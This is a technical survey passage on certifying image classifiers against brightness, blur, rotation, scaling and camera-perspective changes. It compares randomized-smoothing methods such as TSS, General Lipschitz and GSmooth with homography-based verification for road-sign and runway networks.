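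### The vote and the network inside it

As with pixel noise, the certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, makes the same distinction. With σ = 0.3, only 4% of the random offsets lie within 0.015 of zero. A network could mislabel every image in that band, including the unaltered photograph, and the correct label could still get 96% of the vote and be certified.

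Results for translation suggest that the vote is also more robust than the network in practice. There are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, so Li and colleagues could compare their method with enumeration, the VeriVis approach of checking every shift. For shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, enumeration certified 65.0% of the images and the vote certified 80.8%. Enumeration is exact, so if it was run on the single network, which is likely given how much computation it takes, the vote is robust on many images where the network is not.

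The system therefore has to run the vote for every decision. On one graphics processor, certifying an ImageNet photograph took about 45 seconds for either brightness or blur, and 326 seconds for contrast and brightness together. Prediction without certification needs far fewer copies. At the speed of the brightness test, 100 copies would take about 0.05 seconds, but the leading label would need about two thirds of the votes to rule out a tie at the 0.1% significance level.

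### Certified accuracy for single and combined changes

Li and colleagues trained their networks on transformed images, with an extra loss term that favors consistent predictions across randomly transformed copies of an image. For ImageNet, they trained an existing ResNet-50, a standard large classifier, for two more epochs. The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet photographs. The attack columns count the images for which a search within the range found no harmful change.

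| Change | Range | Ordinary network under attack | Vote on unaltered images | Vote under attack | Vote, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur | Variance up to 36 | 8.2% | 59.2% | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| Translation | Up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% and ±0.4 | 0.0% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
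| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | Variance up to 10, up to 10 pixels, ±20% and ±0.2 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 32.8% |

The share of images on which the vote is truly robust lies between the last two columns. For brightness and blur, the two columns are nearly equal, so a better proof could certify almost no additional images. For the four changes together, they differ by almost 15 points.

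The ordinary network classifies 74.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so voting over brightness lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points and voting over strong blur lowers it by 15. However, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) reports that voting over synthesized views of radar images improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Each vote required more computation than one over pixel noise, and the results measure resistance to particular attacks, not certified ranges.

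Certified accuracy also fell on the smaller datasets as changes were combined. On CIFAR-10 it was 87.0% for brightness, 82.4% for contrast and brightness, and 58.2% for all four changes, even though the ranges for all four were much narrower. On MNIST the figures were 98.2%, 97.6% and 90.2%. DeepG, running on its own networks for about 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the CIFAR-10 images for contrast and brightness changes of up to 30%.

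The formula for contrast and brightness helps to explain the decline. Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k(x + b), where k controls the contrast and b the brightness. If the classifier then applies random parameters ε₁ and ε₂, the result is

e^(k + ε₁)(x + b + e^(−k)ε₂).

The contrast change has rescaled the random brightness offset, so the combination is resolvable but not additive. Li and colleagues first bound how much this rescaling can alter the shares, which gives adjusted values p̃A and p̃B. The label is then certain to stay the same if

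√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < ½(Φ⁻¹(p̃A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃B)),

where σ and τ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂. The two changes draw on the same lead. If each term under the root equals 1, the required share is 92%, compared with 84% for one of them alone.

Blur raises the required share of votes further. With the random distributions used for the combined test on ImageNet, certifying against a blur of variance 10 alone would require 93% of the votes. Adding shifts of 10 pixels, brightness changes of 0.2 and contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.25 raises this to about 99.5%. The random copies are also harder to recognise, because each undergoes all four changes.

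### General Lipschitz

TSS requires a separate derivation for each new combination. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure that works for any resolvable transformation with smoothly distributed random parameters. Gamma correction, for example, is resolvable because raising a pixel to the power r and then to the power s is the same as raising it once to the power rs.

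The procedure limits how fast the correct label's share h can change as the transformation parameter β moves away from the value that leaves the image unchanged. For each β and each possible share, it finds the hypothetical network whose share would change fastest. The resulting limit on the rate has the form p(h)·g(β), where p depends only on the share and g only on the parameter. Adding up g along a path to β gives ĝ(β), and integrating 1/p gives a function ξ. The label is certified along the whole path if h is above one half and

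ĝ(β) < ξ(½) − ξ(1 − h).

For brightness with normal random offsets, ĝ(β) is |β| and ξ(h) is σΦ⁻¹(h), so the condition becomes |β| < σΦ⁻¹(h), the same as in TSS with pB = 1 − pA. With σ = 0.3, a vote share near one half can change by up to 13 percentage points per 0.1 of brightness, while a share of 95% can initially change at only about 3.4 points per 0.1. A single limit on the rate for all shares would have to allow the faster rate, so it would certify much smaller brightness changes.

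For other transformations, Korzh and colleagues estimate p and g from random samples on a grid of parameter values. This weakens the guarantee, because the stated error probability of 0.1% covers the vote but not the errors in these two functions. Korzh and colleagues show that these errors shrink as the number of samples grows. One of their bounds, on the error in a cumulative distribution, requires about 38,000 samples for an accuracy of 0.01 and 3.8 million for 0.001. The certificates in their experiments include no explicit allowance for such errors.

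The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 random copies of each. The TSS figures come from Korzh and colleagues' own comparison, and a dash means they report no figure.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Gamma | 1 to 2 | 66% | – |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4 and 0.6 to 2 | 62% | – |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4 and ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
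| Translation | ±56 pixels | 49% | 28% |
| Brightness and translation | ±0.2 and ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
| Contrast and translation | 0.8 to 1.2 and ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast, brightness and translation | 0.8 to 1.2, ±0.2 and ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Translation, blur, brightness and contrast | ±3 pixels, 1 to 3, ±0.1 and 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% | – |

Certification works well for gamma combined with contrast but poorly for contrast combined with translation. Korzh and colleagues explain that in the poor cases the random changes are so strong that the correct label often gets less than half the votes. This weakness comes from the chosen distributions and networks, not from a limit on what voting can certify. Li and colleagues' figure of 32.8% already covers contrast and brightness changes of up to 20% together with 10-pixel shifts and blur.

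The table's comparison with TSS is also less clear than it looks. For translation with normal random shifts, the two methods reduce to the same formula, so the gap between 49% and 28% probably comes from differences in training, sampling or implementation. Similar doubts apply to a third method. *GSmooth* (2022) extends voting to transformations that do not compose, such as defocus and zoom blur. For Gaussian blur, it reports results close to those of TSS, but it certified no images in Korzh and colleagues' tests.

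General Lipschitz was faster than TSS for contrast and brightness but slower for brightness and translation. For contrast and brightness, it took 170 seconds to construct its two functions, which it does once per network and transformation, and then 1,350 seconds to certify all 500 images, or 2.7 seconds each. TSS took 1,675 seconds in total. For brightness and translation, certification took 2,905 seconds with General Lipschitz and 1,500 seconds with TSS.

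## Rotation by random voting, and the error that interpolation adds

The certificate for a vote over random brightness offsets requires that two offsets applied in a row equal a single offset by their sum. Rotating a pixel image twice does not generally match rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates between grid points and blurs the image a little. Shifting a row of pixels has the same problem. Moving the row 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and moving it another half pixel gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single move by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0, without any blur. The ℓ2 distance between the results of the two half-pixel moves and the single move is about 0.61.

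Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first built a vote over random rotations that ignored interpolation error. It worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10, an attack that tried 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees and kept the worst one lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 91% to 26%, while the vote's accuracy under attack was 85%. But the radius formula gave false guarantees. For 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images, a rotation within the supposedly certified range changed the vote's answer. When they blackened everything outside a central circle, so that no corners rotated out of the frame, this happened for 10 images. When they also replaced each pair of successive rotations with a single rotation through the combined angle, it happened for none, so interpolation had caused all 10 failures.

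### Pixel noise that covers the error

Write R(x, θ) for the image x rotated by θ with interpolation. If someone rotates x by γ and the classifier then adds a random rotation β, the network receives R(R(x, γ), β), whereas the proof needs R(x, β + γ). Suppose these two images are never more than a distance E apart:

‖R(R(x, γ), β) − R(x, β + γ)‖₂ ≤ E.

Fischer and colleagues nest two votes to keep an error of this size from changing the label. The inner vote adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of one rotated copy, as in ordinary randomized smoothing, and its label counts only if it certifies an ℓ2 ball of radius E or more. Both images in the formula then get the same label. The outer vote collects these labels over many random rotations. For these labels, rotating by one angle and then another is equivalent to rotating once by their sum, so the formula for brightness gives a certified range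 of angles.

Nesting multiplies the computation. For an MNIST digit, 200 random rotations with 10,000 noisy copies of each require two million network runs, which took 22 seconds. The inner vote also has to be nearly unanimous when E is large. With E = 1.2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, as in one of the ImageNet tests, at least 99.2% of the noisy copies must agree.

To find E, the method draws random values of β and, for each, uses interval arithmetic to bound the error over all angles γ an attacker might choose. It accepts a value of E for an image if the error is below E for at least 99.9% of the random rotations, and it subtracts the remaining 0.1% from the winning label's share. Slightly blurring every image and adding a black border before classification keeps the error small. The method then uses one value of E for a whole dataset and estimates, from a further sample, the fraction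 of images for which it holds.

The table gives the results for rotation. Restricted ImageNet is a 10-class subset of ImageNet, and the accuracy column is for the network without voting.

| Dataset | E | Images for which E holds | Accuracy | Certified, ±10° | Certified, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.45 | 99% | 98% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 99% | 56% | 30% | 25% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 78% | 72% | 61% |
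| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 38% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 38% | 12% | 6% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, released after two TSS developers pointed out a bug in the original code.

The third column matters as much as the last. On ImageNet with E = 0.95, the vote certifies 12% of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, but the bound may fail for 25% of images, so in the worst case it fails for every certified image. With E = 1.35, the vote certifies 6%, and at most one percentage point of that can be lost in this way. Formally, the ImageNet certificates also hold only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Bounding the error over all angles took too much computation for large images, so the largest error over ten random angles was used instead.

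### Votes at closely spaced angles

TSS, the system by Li and colleagues, avoids successive rotations altogether. For rotation, its classifier votes over ordinary pixel noise and never rotates the image it receives. The proof starts from the original image, rotates it to N evenly spaced angles α₁ to α_N, and runs the noise vote on each result. Every vote certifies an ℓ2 ball around its rotated image. If these balls cover the entire curve of rotated images, the label is the same at every angle. A sufficient condition is

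max over α of min over i of ‖R(x, α) − R(x, αᵢ)‖₂ < r,

where r is the smallest of the N certified radii.

The left side is hard to compute because the worst angle lies somewhere between two samples, so TSS bounds it with a second, finer grid of n angles in each gap. These extra angles need only pixel comparisons, not votes. Let g(α) be the squared distance between R(x, α) and one of the sampled images. Between two neighbouring angles on the fine grid, a distance w apart, g cannot exceed the mean of its values at the two ends plus Lw, where L is a Lipschitz constant. TSS computes L from the short arc along which each pixel's source position travels. A pixel at distance d from the image centre contributes at most 2d times the product of the strongest contrast between neighbouring pixels on that arc and the brightest value there. L is the sum of these bounds over all pixels and colours.

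With N = 556 and n = 200, computing this bound took less than 2 seconds on average for CIFAR-10, and the result can be reused for any network. Without the fine grid, the same precision would require votes at about 110,000 angles instead of 556. Each vote uses up to 10,000 noisy copies, but TSS ends it early once the radius is certain to be large enough. TSS stops checking an image at the first angle that fails.

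Like Fischer and colleagues, Li and colleagues blacken the part of the image outside the largest centred circle, about 21% of the area if the image is square. This discards information, but it also prevents new scenery that enters the corners when the camera rolls from affecting the classifier. DeepG's certificates don't cover this new scenery.

Scaling also interpolates and has a bound of the same kind. The table gives results for 500 test images per dataset. The attack columns again count the correctly classified images for which a search found no harmful change.

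| Change | Dataset | Range | Vote, certified | Vote under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | MNIST | ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotation | CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation | ImageNet | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | ±30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| Scaling | ImageNet | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
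| Rotation and brightness | ImageNet | ±30° and ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

The vote correctly classified 30.4% of the ImageNet photographs and certified them against every rotation within 30 degrees. The best comparable figure from Fischer and colleagues is 16%, but they used a weaker network and their guarantee covers only random angles.

On ImageNet, though, the ordinary network withstood the rotation attack about as well as the vote did, and it withstood the scaling attack on 49.8% of the images, compared with 36.4% for the vote. An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because some of those images may fail at a scale that the search missed. There are unlikely to be many, since the search covers a single parameter. Someone who needs robustness to scaling but no proof would probably do better without the vote. When brightness changes as well, the vote does better, because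 the ordinary network then withstands the attack on only 21.2% of the images.

### When the original image is missing

All these certificates apply to test images whose untransformed originals are available. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same point about smoothing in general, where the certified radius comes from votes on noisy copies of the clean input. A deployed system receives an image x′ that someone may already have rotated and has no access to the original x.

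If an image x′ is within a distance r of the original x, then x is also within r of x′, so a norm-ball certificate of radius r around x′ covers x. Rotation lacks this symmetry, because turning x′ back by the same angle interpolates a second time and does not recover x. A proof that the label of x′ stays the same under all further rotations therefore does not guarantee anything about the label of x.

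Fischer and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a certified accuracy on a test set, used to estimate accuracy on new images from the same source. An individual guarantee applies to a single incoming image and establishes that its label is the one the untransformed original would have received. They classify DeepG and an early version of TSS as providing only distributional guarantees.

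Their nested vote can provide a guarantee for an individual image if E is known. Voting on x′ is then equivalent to voting on copies of x whose random angles centre on γ instead of zero. If the certified range is wider than γ, moving the centre back to zero cannot change the winner, so x has the same label. The simplest choice for E is the value estimated from the training images, though there is a small chance that this value does not hold for the new image. With this choice, the method certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits had the same label as the original and that label was correct, for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

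The stricter alternative bounds every original that could have produced x′. In Fischer and colleagues' example, an image of a digit rotated by an angle between 23 and 26 degrees has a value of about 0.90 at position (5, 1). Turning that position back by every angle in the range gives a box of possible source positions, from 4.06 to 4.21 in one direction and from 2.85 to 3.11 in the other. Interpolation produced the 0.90 as a weighted average of four original pixels, including the one at (3, 3). That pixel's weight depends on where in the box the source lies and can be as low as 0.37. The other three pixels then have a combined weight of 0.63 and cannot be brighter than 1, so they contributed at most 0.63. The pixel at (3, 3) therefore contributed at least 0.27, and its value must be at least 0.27/0.37, or about 0.73.

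The box overlaps two cells of the pixel grid, each with its own four neighbours, and the method keeps the weaker of the two limits, here 0.72. It then combines the limits from all rotated pixels that could have drawn on (3, 3), which narrows the range to between 0.73 and 1. Repeating this for every pixel gives each one an interval. In further rounds, the method replaces the initial limits of 0 and 1 for the neighbouring pixels with the intervals found so far. It also splits the range of angles into slices, and if a slice leaves some pixel with no possible value, the true angle is not in that slice. The method then uses interval arithmetic to bound the interpolation error over all the remaining originals and angles, which gives an E for this image.

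On MNIST, an attacker rotated digits by up to 10 degrees, choosing the worst of 100 angles. The vote labelled 82% of the attacked images correctly, and for 81% it certified that the label matched that of the original image. Bounding the error took 0.26 seconds per image and voting took 25 seconds. For shifts of up to one pixel, the vote labelled 75% correctly and certified 59%.

The method fails on ImageNet photographs, where the estimates of E were around 40 and a usable value would be 2 or less. Judging by the example, one reason may be that photographs are full of middle tones, while handwritten digits are mostly black or white. If an original pixel has weight w in a rotated pixel of value v, the original pixel's value must lie between 1 − (1 − v)/w and v/w. With w = 0.37, any v between 0.37 and 0.63 rules out no values for the original pixel on the first pass.

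Even where it works, the individual guarantee assumes that software rotated a pixel image by an angle in the stated range, using a known interpolation rule. This assumption fits an attacker who edits files. When the camera itself is rotated, there is no original pixel image to recover, and the method's bound does not cover the photograph the camera would have taken while level.

### A network that imitates the transformation

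Both approaches depend on formulas for the transformation. *GSmooth*, a 2022 method by Hao, Ying and colleagues, replaces the formula with a surrogate, a neural network trained to produce the transformed image from the original and a parameter. This allows it to certify robustness to changes that earlier certificates could not handle, including defocus blur, which spreads each point over a disc; zoom blur, which draws streaks away from the centre; rotational blur, which draws arcs around the centre; and pixelation, which replaces detail with coarse blocks.

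The surrogate has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum of the two codes into an image. Inside the sum, parameters almost add up. They don't do so exactly, because a second transformation has to encode the output of the first one again. GSmooth covers the mismatch with a second source of randomness. Besides a random parameter with standard deviation σ₁, the vote adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the code. The enlarged parameter space thus has one extra dimension for every pixel value. When F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

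(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), with M = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures the mismatch as the largest difference, over the parameter range, between how fast the code of the transformed image changes with the parameter and how fast F₁ does. If D is zero, the formula reduces to the one for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, a mismatch of 0.1 shortens the radius by about 11%, and a mismatch of 1 shortens it to a fifth. More noise in the code reduces this loss but makes the copies harder to recognise. In one test with rotational blur on CIFAR-10, raising σ₂ from 0.10 to 0.25 lowered certified accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%.

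The table gives GSmooth's certified accuracy. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The ranges for the blurs and pixelation use the paper's own scales and have no units.

| Change | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 50° on MNIST, 10° on the others | 95.7% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| Scaling | 30% | 95.9% | 54.3% | 31.2% |
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
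| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |

For rotation and scaling, TSS scored 1.3 to 6.6 points higher in the same comparison. Hao and colleagues suggest that TSS's Lipschitz bound, designed for these two transformations, may explain the difference.

GSmooth's main theorem certifies robustness to the surrogate rather than the true transformation. A further theorem shows that if the surrogate's output is always within a distance ε of the true image, and ε is small enough, the true radius is at least the surrogate's radius times 1 − Aε, where A depends on the slopes of the surrogate's layers. The paper states that its results include this correction and that the effect is negligible in practice, but it reports neither ε nor A. The correction could be substantial. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values,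 so a typical error of 0.01 in each gives a distance of about 0.55, which leaves no certified range if A is 1.8 or more.

It is also hard to obtain a bound that always holds for a trained network, because tests on sample images only show the errors in those samples. M has a similar problem, because it comes from a numerical search, and if the search misses the maximum, the certified range is too wide. The attack tests are consistent with the certificates. For defocus blur on CIFAR-10, 25.5% of the images survived an attack, compared with 25.0% certified. But the two averages can agree even if some of the certified images fail. The blur figures are therefore better read as estimates than as proved ranges, unlike TSS's rotation figures, which rest on an error bound computed for each image.

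More recent work still uses learned changes. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, voting over synthesized radar views withstood attacks substantially better than voting over pixel noise with the same number of classifier runs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still cites work by Fischer and colleagues for geometric transformations.

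*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does not use voting. A vision-language model maps images and text to points in a shared space, called embeddings, and labels an image by the closest text. The method takes two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and rotates the image's embedding within the plane that the two text embeddings span. The boundaries between labels have exact formulas in this space, so the method can compute where the label changes. In one example, the label remains "gyoza" until the change reaches 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then becomes "samosa". The calculation is exact for that path through the embedding space, but there is no proof that the path corresponds to photographs of increasingly triangular gyoza.

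## Camera movement in front of a flat surface: road signs and runways

Software that rotates an image turns the whole frame about its centre, but a camera that turns or travels also changes the perspective, so a square road sign can appear as a trapezoid. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) verified networks against changes in lighting and against affine transformations, which keep parallel lines parallel and so exclude changes in perspective. In May 2026, Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, extended linear pixel bounds to perspective changes for scenes that are mostly flat.

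### Two views of one plane

The pinhole model treats a camera as a single point through which all light passes on its way to a flat image. Suppose a scene point P lies X to the right of the camera, Y below it and Z ahead of it. Measured from the pixel straight ahead of the camera, P appears at

a = f·X/Z, b = f·Y/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. The division by the depth Z makes distant objects look small.

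A pixel's position fixes the direction of the scene point but not its distance. Once the camera travels, the point's new position in the picture depends on that distance, so in general no formula converts pixel positions in one picture into positions in the other. A flat surface supplies the missing information. Its points satisfy n·P + d = 0, where n is a vector perpendicular to the surface and d depends on how far away the surface is. For all of them, −(n·P)/d therefore equals 1. The camera's movement changes the coordinates P to RP + t, where R is a rotation matrix and t is a shift. Multiplying t by this 1 gives

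RP + t = RP − t(nᵀP)/d = (R − t·nᵀ/d)P.

The point's own depth has dropped out. Let K be the matrix that multiplies the first two coordinates by f. Then K⁻¹ turns pixels into directions, K turns directions back into pixels, and the mapping between the two pictures is the homography

H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

H turns (a, b, 1) into three numbers, and dividing each of the first two by the third gives the new pixel position. If the third number is the same for every pixel, the mapping is affine. Otherwise it includes perspective.

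Yaw, a turn to the left or right, shows the difference. The camera does not travel, so t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula. After a turn by ψ, the pixel at (a, b) takes its value from this position in the original picture:

a₀ = f·(f sin ψ + a cos ψ)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ),

b₀ = f·b/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ).

The formula for a rotation within the image plane has similar sines and cosines but no denominator, and the rotation keeps every pixel at the same distance from the centre. With f = 100 and a yaw of 10 degrees, the pixel at (50, 50) comes from (74.2, 55.7), and the one at (−50, 50) comes from (−29.7, 46.7). The new picture squeezes 55.7 rows of the original into 50 on its right side and stretches 46.7 rows over 50 on its left, so rectangles become trapezoids.

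### A Lipschitz constant despite the division

As in DeepG, making a line a sound bound on a pixel's curve requires a Lipschitz constant for the gap between them. With perspective, such a constant may not exist, because the denominator reaches zero when tan ψ = f/a. At that angle, the pixel's viewing ray is perpendicular to the camera's original direction, and the pixel's source position goes to infinity. The pixel value stays within its usual range, but its rate of change has no finite bound near that angle.

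For the pixel at (50, 50), the singular angle is 63.4 degrees. Durand and colleagues found singular angles between 72 and 90 degrees in their images and tested yaw only up to 20 degrees, so the problem never arises within the range. There, a valid constant is

L = |slope of the line| + Cₐ·Sₐ + C_b·S_b.

Cₐ and C_b are the steepest contrasts between neighbouring pixels, horizontally and vertically, and Sₐ and S_b are the highest speeds at which the source position moves in those directions. Taking each maximum separately can make L larger than necessary, but never too small. The horizontal speed for yaw is

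f(f² + a²)/(f cos ψ − a sin ψ)².

For the pixel in the example, this speed rises from 2.2 pixels per degree at the start of the turn to 2.7 at 10 degrees. Both speeds are always highest at one end of the range, so the method only has to evaluate them at a few angles.

The slope term is easy to overlook, but without it L can be too small and the resulting bounds unsound. Durand and colleagues initially left it out of their code, and they list adding it among their corrections of April 2026.

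The rest follows the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues, with two lines below each pixel's curve and two above. For 5-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the new implementation took 99 seconds per image to compute the bounds, while a version of the original took 910.

Durand and colleagues then pass the lines to VENUS, a complete verifier they adapted to accept sloped bounds. VENUS describes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive. A solver then searches for an image between the lines that the network labels differently. As with rotation, an image it finds may not correspond to any real camera movement.

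### Results by movement

The tests used networks from past verification competitions and 100 images from each dataset, varying one movement at a time. Roll is a turn about the viewing axis and pitch is a tilt up or down. The table gives the share of images with a certificate. Any number in brackets is how many images the verifier ran out of time on. The MNIST network is the smallest of three.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10, base network | CIFAR-10, wide network | Road signs |
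|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 73% (11) | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% (1) | 5% (47) | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% (1) | 6% (50) | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 19% (33) | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 85% (3) | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 33% (28) | 0% |

The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 checks in the road-sign column, so the network's robustness is unknown in those cases. In the other 422, the network misclassified the original picture or the verifier found a misclassified image between the lines. The wide CIFAR-10 network also has many undecided cases. For yaw, it is robust over the enclosure on between 6% and 56% of images, so it may be far more robust than the base network, whose range is 7% to 8%.

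Durand and colleagues attribute the high figures for roll and sideways travel to both movements being affine, and so closer to the changes used in training networks. Vertical travel is evidence against this explanation. By their own formulas it only stretches the picture, so it is affine too, yet the base CIFAR-10 network has certificates for just 24% of the images.

How much the picture changes probably matters more. A singular angle of 72 degrees corresponds to a pixel whose line of sight is 18 degrees to the side. If that pixel is at the edge of a 28-pixel MNIST image, 5 degrees of yaw shifts the picture by nearly 4 pixels, while 5 degrees of roll moves the middle of the border by only 1.2 pixels and the centre not at all. A metre of travel also changes the picture more when the camera is close to the surface, so the last three rows depend on the assumed height.

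The formulas for travel also assume that the surface is the ground and that the camera is above it, looking straight ahead. Sideways travel then shears the picture, because nearby ground shifts further than distant ground. A road sign on a pole faces the camera, so all its points have the same depth and sideways travel would shift them all equally. The last three figures in the road-sign column therefore apply to a sign painted on the road.

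### Larger turns and invented borders

On MNIST, the certified share falls as the range of yaw grows, from 76% at 1 degree to 68% at 2, 57% at 3, 41% at 4, 25% at 5 and 0% at 10. Part of this fall is unavoidable because yaw pushes digits out of the frame. MNIST digits have a margin of about 4 pixels, and a yaw of 10 degrees shifts them by about 7.6, which cuts off part of many digits. At 20 degrees the shift is about 16 pixels and most of the digit is outside the frame, so no classifier could be expected to recognize it.

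The turn also brings new scenery into view on the other side, which the software has to fill in with padding. Durand and colleagues compared five kinds of padding for yaw on CIFAR-10.

| Range of yaw | Black | Grey | Edge pixels repeated | Mirror image | Copy from the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| Up to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

Repeating or mirroring the edge continues the picture without a break, whereas the other three padding methods usually leave a sharp border. That border alone seems to make about eight more images in a hundred fail at 2.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the choice of padding hardly matters because few images pass with any method. Mirrored padding did not help the road-sign network either.

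None of these fillings matches what a camera would record. A road sign classifier usually receives a small crop from a larger picture, so a certificate could simply use the real pixels beside the crop instead of padding, although the tests did not do this.

### Weak networks or loose bounds

The low figures combine real failures of the network with failures on images that no camera view would produce, because the verifier checks everything in the enclosure. Each test enclosed the whole range of angles at once. Durand and colleagues call input splitting the usual remedy for large ranges, and Super-DeepG's gains from narrower slices suggest that it could help substantially.

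The tolerance of the bounds adds slack that splitting cannot remove. In these tests the tolerance was 0.01, and the method shifts every line by that amount to be safe, so the bounds allow even a constant pixel to vary by 0.01 in either direction. For a camera that doesn't move, the enclosure is therefore an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01, or 2.55/255. This is slightly larger than the 2/255 ball, which is already demanding for CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification.

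For a network without such training, the tolerance alone may make the proof fail. This is likely for the road-sign network, since Durand and colleagues note that such networks already fail simpler norm-ball tests. Running the verifier with a range of zero degrees would show how many of the 100 signs it can certify without any camera movement. The 0% result also shouldn't be extended to road-sign classifiers in general, since the tests covered only one such network.

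Real failures are easy to find when only one number varies. Testing a hundred yaw angles takes a hundred runs of the network, and any wrong label is a real failure. DeepG's tests included random trials to look for such failures. The homography results include no such sweep, so we cannot tell how many images went uncertified because the network misclassifies them under some camera movement and how many because the bounds were too loose.

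Scale remains a problem. Computing the pixel bounds took about 45 times as long as running the verifier on CIFAR-10, but on the road signs the verifier took 18 times as long as computing the bounds.

### A classifier for runway visibility

Durand and colleagues also trained a network to tell whether a runway is visible, which could inform a pilot's decision to land or abandon the approach. They took pictures from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. They labeled a picture as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it covered less than one pixel. They left out the pictures in between, where a distant runway is hardest to see.

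On the test set, the network detected 161 of 187 runways and raised 36 false alarms in 469 pictures without a runway. It was trained with rotated, shifted and perspective-distorted copies of pictures, but without any method aimed at robustness. The method certified 16% of correctly classified pictures against translations of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1 degree.

Ten centimetres is a tiny movement for an aircraft. If a level camera at a height of 60 metres moves sideways by that much, the ground at the bottom edge of a 32-pixel picture shifts by less than 0.03 pixels. Even at a sharp edge between black and white, a pixel's value would change by less than 0.03, and most pixels would change far less. If the runway test used the same tolerance of 0.01, it would exceed the real change in most of the picture. The 16% may then reflect the network's sensitivity to pixel noise more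 than its response to camera movement.

A turn of 1 degree is a more substantial test, since it shifts a picture of this size by nearly a pixel if the field of view is 36 degrees. Only 1% of the pictures passed, which is surprising because the training copies had included much larger turns. The enclosure may again explain the result. DeepG certified many more shifted digits when training included adversarial pixel noise as well as shifted copies, and the runway network had no training against such noise.

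### Where the flat-scene model applies

If the camera only rotates, the scene does not have to be flat, because the formula for yaw does not include depth. Certificates for yaw, pitch and roll can therefore cover a street with buildings at any distance, except for the scenery that padding replaces. However, the camera must rotate about its own optical centre. If it is mounted a metre ahead of the point about which a vehicle turns, 5 degrees of yaw also moves it about 9 centimetres sideways.

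The formula for camera travel requires a flat scene. Road markings, runways, landing pads and the work surface in front of a robot arm are good candidates. A road sign is flat, but the trees behind it are not in its plane and shift by a different amount. The error also depends on an object's height. The roof of a 10-metre hangar is only 50 metres below a camera flying at 60 metres, so it shifts 1.2 times as far as the formula predicts for the ground. This hardly matters if the camera travels a few centimetres, but for larger movements in a scene with depth, the proof needs a three-dimensional model.

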